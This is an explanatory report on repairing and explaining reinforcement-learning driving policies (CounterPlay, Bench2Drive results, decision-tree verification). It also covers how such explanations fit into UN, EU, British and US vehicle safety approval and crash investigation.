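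The results on Bench2Drive cover three kinds of model. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations:

| Model | Driving score, before → after | Routes completed successfully | Merging tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.5 → 75.8 | 53.6% → 56.4% | 46.3% → 40.0% |
| MindDrive | 62.6 → 67.5 | 40.5% → 46.4% | 26.3% → 37.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.4 → 71.1 | 45.5% → 50.5% | 43.8% → 40.0% |

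All three models improved overall, but two became worse at merging, the skill closest to moving into a closing gap. An engineer who looked only at the overall score would miss this decline. The percentages are consistent with 80 merging tests, with HiP-AD passing five fewer than before and SparseDriveV2 three fewer. Chen and colleagues report one training run for each model, so another run might not show the same decline.

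When the parts of the method were added to SparseDriveV2 one at a time, scoring the untaken candidates raised the driving score from 66.5 to 68.4, and adding the penalties from CARLA raised it to 71.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the penalties, which are feedback on what the car actually did.

### CounterPlay: retrying a failure in another style

A two-second simulation may start too late to prevent a failure. CounterPlay, by Wei and colleagues, restarts the drive from an earlier moment. It works on a self-play policy that takes a driving style as an extra input, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively.

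The method stores the simulator's state every half-second. After a collision, a departure from the road or a timeout, it uses the policy's own value estimates to choose where to restart. It sets a threshold halfway between the highest recent value and the value at the failure:

threshold = V_max − 0.5 × (V_max − V_failure)

If the value was 0.8 three seconds before the failure, 0.6 two seconds before, 0.3 one second before and 0.2 at the end, the threshold is 0.5. The method therefore restarts two seconds before the failure, the last stored moment when the value was above the threshold.

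From there, it reruns the original style alongside five retries, ranging from cautious to aggressive. The other vehicles react to each retry. To compare the styles fairly, the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every vehicle at every step and reuses it in all the branches. Suppose the ego vehicle moves left if the number is below its probability of LEFT, and the number is 0.5. A cautious style with a probability of 0.2 brakes, and an aggressive one with a probability of 0.6 moves left. Because both use the same number, the difference comes from the style. With separate draws, the cautious style might have drawn 0.1 and moved left by chance.

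A retry can still succeed only because of the particular numbers used. The method therefore selects the best retry that completes the task without causing a new or earlier accident for any other vehicle, and runs it again with new numbers. About 41 per cent of searches found an acceptable retry, and 88 per cent of those passed the second run. The policy then learns to reproduce the successful driving when its style input is set to normal.

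Wei and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 difficult traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, each with eight kinds of simulated traffic. They compared it with a policy that spent the same extra training on ordinary self-play. The last two columns show how often each policy completed the task safely:

| Outcome with the original policy | Share of tests | After more self-play | After CounterPlay |
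|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Timed out | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Collision, ego vehicle at fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Collision, ego vehicle not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

Most of the improvement was in timeouts, in which the original policy kept waiting for a gap. Bad lane changes are counted in the third row, where the advantage over ordinary training was much smaller and varied between training runs. Collisions in which the ego vehicle was at fault fell from 3.8 per cent of tests to 2.6 per cent with CounterPlay and 2.2 per cent with more self-play. CounterPlay also failed about one in 20 of the tasks that the original policy had completed.

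The choice of style mattered more than the random draws. The full method scored 66.6 on the benchmark, compared with 59.8 when every retry kept the original style and changed only its random draws, and 58.7 with more self-play. Skipping the second run barely changed the score but raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent.

CounterPlay's records could help an engineer by showing when a different driving style would have prevented a failure. They don't show which of the four causes was responsible, and the right repair may depend on the cause. If the policy never receives the position of a car coming up from behind, no retry can teach it to tell a safe gap from a closing one. Training might only make it change lanes less often everywhere.

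Carmakers have taken part in this research. Two of CRAFT's authors work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and three of CounterPlay's four authors are affiliated with CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, which partly funded the work. Both papers report only simulator tests, and neither describes use in production cars.

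## What explanations can contribute to safety approval

A repaired policy still needs permission to drive on public roads. To get it, manufacturers increasingly have to present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The rules call for explanations of how the system works and why it is safe, but much less for explanations of why it made a particular manoeuvre.

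### UN and EU rules

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts under separate treaties, and neither automatically binds every country. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each member is expected to start a process for adopting such a regulation but can decline in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in December 2026. Members have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do (United Nations, 2026).

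Japan's representative told the forum that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA's list of the global regulation's main provisions also includes driving performance, interaction with users and the manufacturer's testing, but not reasons for individual manoeuvres. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) uses the word "explain", but in reference to how manufacturers apply the standard of a competent and careful human driver.

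Regulators know that learned systems pose a special problem. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents. Japan proposed identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules.

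EU law already contains explicit duties to explain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, or park themselves. Four of its provisions come closest to the subject:

| Provision | Operative words | What the manufacturer or system must account for |
|---|---|---|
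| Annex III, Part 2, point 3.1 | Functions, control strategies and safety concept "shall be explained" | The design |
| Annex III, Part 2, point 3.3.1 | "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" | Every input, in general |
| Annex III, Part 2, point 3.5.5.4 | "understandable and logical" | The safety argument |
| Annex II, point 9.3.3 | "Reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" | A logged event |

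The second provision is hard to meet with a neural network because the effect of one input depends on the others. A closing speed of 5 m/s matters when the car ahead is 20 m away but hardly matters at 200 m. One counterfactual state would not adequately describe this dependence. Behaviour measures like those of Rachum and colleagues come closer because they cover many observations.

The fourth provision covers single events, such as the start of a lane change. The system has to store the start of a lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. A rule-based planner could log "slower vehicle ahead" as the reason because that condition set off the manoeuvre. For an end-to-end policy, a separate explanation method would have to supply the reason, and the logging rules include no test of whether a recorded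 reason is true.

A 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, requires something close to a counterfactual test, though it doesn't use the term. Testers of self-parking cars place a small object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object. This shows that the car responds to the object but not which feature of the object the software responds to, and a car that also stopped for shadows could pass.

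The EU's AI Act adds little for now. As adopted in 2024, it leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to vehicle law, and its right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover a car's manoeuvres. When the Commission writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These include transparency, so a stronger duty could still follow.

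### Britain, the United States and voluntary standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. It requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because this standard concerns how the vehicle drives, a manufacturer could meet it without being able to explain any of the vehicle's individual decisions.

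In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving in July 2026, but the guidance is voluntary and comments remain open until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, including the safety case, verification and data recording, but none is specifically about explaining decisions.

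Industry standards, which are usually voluntary, also shape safety cases. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Researchers at the University of York have adapted their machine-learning assurance guidance for reinforcement learning, calling the result AMLAS-RL. Counterfactual tests could supply evidence under all four, particularly about triggering conditions, but none prescribes such tests.

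### From one scene to a whole operating domain

A counterfactual state concerns a single scene, but a safety case needs claims about the whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a shuttle on town roads with a limit of 50 km/h. Its safety case includes this fragment:

1. *Claim:* the shuttle yields to every pedestrian who is crossing its path.
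2. *Supporting claim:* the policy yields because of the pedestrian, not the crossing's paint.
3. *Evidence:* in a recorded scene at a painted crossing, the policy yielded. When engineers removed the pedestrian, it drove on.

A policy that yields only when it detects both a pedestrian and paint would produce the same evidence. As with the added car and the shifted lane markings earlier, the engineers need to test every combination:

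| Pedestrian | Paint | Expected action | What a different action would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yield | The policy fails in the ordinary case |
| Yes | No | Yield | The policy needs the paint |
| No | Yes | Drive on | Paint alone makes it slow down |
| No | No | Drive on | It reacts to something else |

The second row matters most for safety. If people in the training traffic nearly always crossed at painted crossings, training did little to teach the policy the difference. The European Commission's list of example responses gives the same responses (yield, decelerate, stop) for pedestrians inside and outside a crosswalk. The third row is less dangerous because a shuttle that slows at an empty crossing is only being cautious, but this behavior still contradicts the supporting claim as worded.

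Passing in one place is weak evidence of passing elsewhere in the town. The engineers might vary five vehicle speeds, three walking speeds, six starting positions, three kinds of lighting, four road layouts and four types of pedestrian. That makes 4,320 situations, and running each with all four combinations takes 17,280 simulations. The grid still has gaps, because tests at 30 and 40 km/h do not establish what happens at 37 km/h.

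Random sampling covers the gaps but gives only a statistical answer. If n independently drawn scenes with pedestrians produce no failures, the failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about

3 / n

With 3,000 scenes, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A fleet that met 10,000 crossing pedestrians a day could still fail to yield to ten of them. The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes in the sample. If the policy fails in a combination that makes up one scene in 10,000, such as a child on an unpainted road at dusk, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of including it.

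The same arithmetic shows why road testing alone is not enough. The EU regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one vehicle.

Explanations are more useful for choosing which scenes to test than for showing that a policy is safe in untested ones. A policy that truly responds to pedestrians should also yield in scenes that nobody has tested, but engineers have only a finite set of tests from which to infer why it yields, so the inference has the same gaps as the tests. To look for faults, engineers can start from a scene in which the policy yields and search for a counterfactual state in which the smallest realistic change makes it drive on.

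Suppose the search finds that at dusk, at 42 km/h, the policy does not yield to a child on an unpainted road, but does yield once the engineers add paint. That one pair refutes both claims, however many other scenes the policy passed. The manufacturer then has several options:

- Retrain the policy and repeat the tests on fresh scenes.
- Narrow the operating domain, for instance to daylight. Excluding unpainted roads would help less, since people also cross where there is no crossing.
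- Show that another component, such as a separate emergency brake, stops the shuttle in time. The claim about the vehicle could then survive, although the claim about the policy is false.
- Replace "every pedestrian" with a failure rate, and show that the rate is acceptable.

The last option has legal limits. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving, so a rare failure does not automatically rule out approval. But the regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h when the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h. If the child was in plain view and walking no faster than 5 km/h, a low average failure rate would not excuse a collision.

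An authority would also ask whether the simulated child and paint resemble real ones. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to understand the limitations of their simulation tools. The EU regulation accepts simulation for situations that are hard to stage, but not in place of its required physical tests. The most informative pairs would therefore have to be repeated on a track, with a dummy pedestrian and removable markings.

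### Policies simple enough to verify

Another approach is to use a policy so simple that engineers can prove claims about it. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) argues that explanations of single decisions are not enough for driving and that a readable model of the whole policy is better. Decision trees are the usual choice because each branch covers a clearly defined region of states.

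Take an invented tree for the lane change. One branch chooses LEFT only if the nearest car in the left lane is at least 20 m ahead and the ego vehicle is gaining on it by at most 10 m/s. After moving over, the ego vehicle can start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by

v × 0.5 + v² / (2 × 4)

where v is the closing speed. In the worst case, v = 10 and the gap shrinks by 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m, which leaves 2.5 m. A lower closing speed or a larger gap only adds room. One calculation therefore covers every state in the branch, including all those between the points of a test grid. The tree also makes counterfactuals trivial to find, since the conditions of the branch are the points at which the decision changes.

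The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the sensors overestimate the gap by 3 m, the real gap may be 17 m and the cars can collide. They can also collide if the other car brakes. The calculation also ignores traffic from behind, and a tree that received only the HighJax observation could not take that traffic into account.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains such a tree to imitate a trained neural network. It uses the network's Q-values to concentrate on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward. The trees performed as well as the original networks. One was proved never to lose a toy game based on Pong, and another to keep a pole balanced on a cart. These guarantees apply because the tree replaces the network. If the network stayed in control and the tree only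 explained it, a proof about the tree would not cover any state in which the two disagreed.

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Can You Trust Your Autonomous Car?* (2021). They trained a neural network with safety distances built into the task, then extracted a decision tree from it. The tree was safer than the network, and they proved that the tree avoided all catastrophic events under linearised dynamics. Linearising approximates a vehicle's behaviour with a simpler model that is accurate near a chosen operating point. On ice or in an emergency swerve, a real car could behave differently from the approximation, and the proof would no longer apply.

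Trees can also be trained directly with reinforcement learning instead of being extracted, as Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) did in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. An ordinary tree is hard to train this way because its yes-or-no splits give no gradient, so they developed a way to optimise a sparse, tree-like model by gradient descent. A small linear formula at the end of each branch sets continuous outputs such as steering. Across six tasks, the trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, by up to 33 per cent in driving scenarios, and needed 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than neural networks. The researchers also ran them on 14 small robot cars. According to the 2023 paper, such trees can also be verified quickly, which opens "the possibility of safety guarantees", a weaker claim than the proofs by Bastani and colleagues.

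Trees work best when their inputs are meaningful quantities, such as gaps and speeds. On a real road, a perception system, usually a neural network, has to extract these from camera images or other sensor data. In the shuttle's safety case, a tree could provably yield whenever its input contained a pedestrian, but the shuttle could still hit a child whom the perception system had missed. Verification would show whether the tree relies on paint, but the perception system might still detect pedestrians more reliably on painted crossings.

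### After a crash

ACTER uses simulation to examine whether another action would have avoided a crash, which is a separate question from why the policy acted as it did. On a real road, investigators can often answer the first question from physics and a reconstruction of the scene, without access to the policy.

Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian who stepped out 25 m ahead while it was doing 50 km/h. Its stopping distance is

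speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The answer depends on the foil, here the driver with whom the investigators compare the shuttle. The EU regulation assumes that an automated vehicle starts emergency braking after 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to reach 6 m/s². Elsewhere, it assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for approaching traffic that has priority. With the same braking force for all three foils, the results are:

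| Foil | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated braking, as the EU regulation assumes | 19.5 m | Stops about 5 m short |
| Driver who reacts in 0.75 s | 26.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h |
| Driver who reacts in 1.5 s | 36.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at 43 km/h |

A well-designed machine could have avoided the crash, but neither of these human drivers could have. A rule that compares the shuttle with a competent and careful human must therefore define that human. The British proposal for the UN guidance allows manufacturers to use different approaches.

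The outcome also depends on where the foil starts. If the pedestrian had stepped out only 10 m ahead, the shuttle would have hit them at about 39 km/h even with the automated braking. But if the shuttle had already slowed to 30 km/h because someone was waiting at the kerb, it could have stopped in 7.9 m. The EU regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists, so investigators have good reason to examine the seconds before the emergency.

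None of this explains why the shuttle failed to brake. The perception system may have missed the pedestrian, the policy may have received the pedestrian's position and failed to respond to it, or another layer may have overridden the policy. Even an unavoidable crash can expose a defect. If the policy failed to respond to the pedestrian at 10 m, it might do the same at 40 m, where braking would have worked. Knowing whether the crash was avoidable helps establish responsibility for it, but preventing the next one requires knowing why the policy acted as it did. Britain's Act provides for inspectors whose task is to understand and reduce such risks, not to assign blame.

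To find out why the policy acted as it did, investigators need its original inputs. For each event, the EU log must record the event type, date, time, position and software version, and a reason where appropriate. The software version identifies which policy to examine, but the log does not have to include camera images or object lists. Its timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m, though crash recorder data can narrow down the timing. The global regulation has broader requirements, and a May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

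Images alone may not be enough to explain a crash if the policy also used radar, maps or its memory of earlier frames. Investigators can check by running the same software version on the unaltered recorded data. If the policy brakes in the replay but did not brake on the road, something is missing from the record, and editing the pedestrian or the paint would explain the replay instead of the crash.
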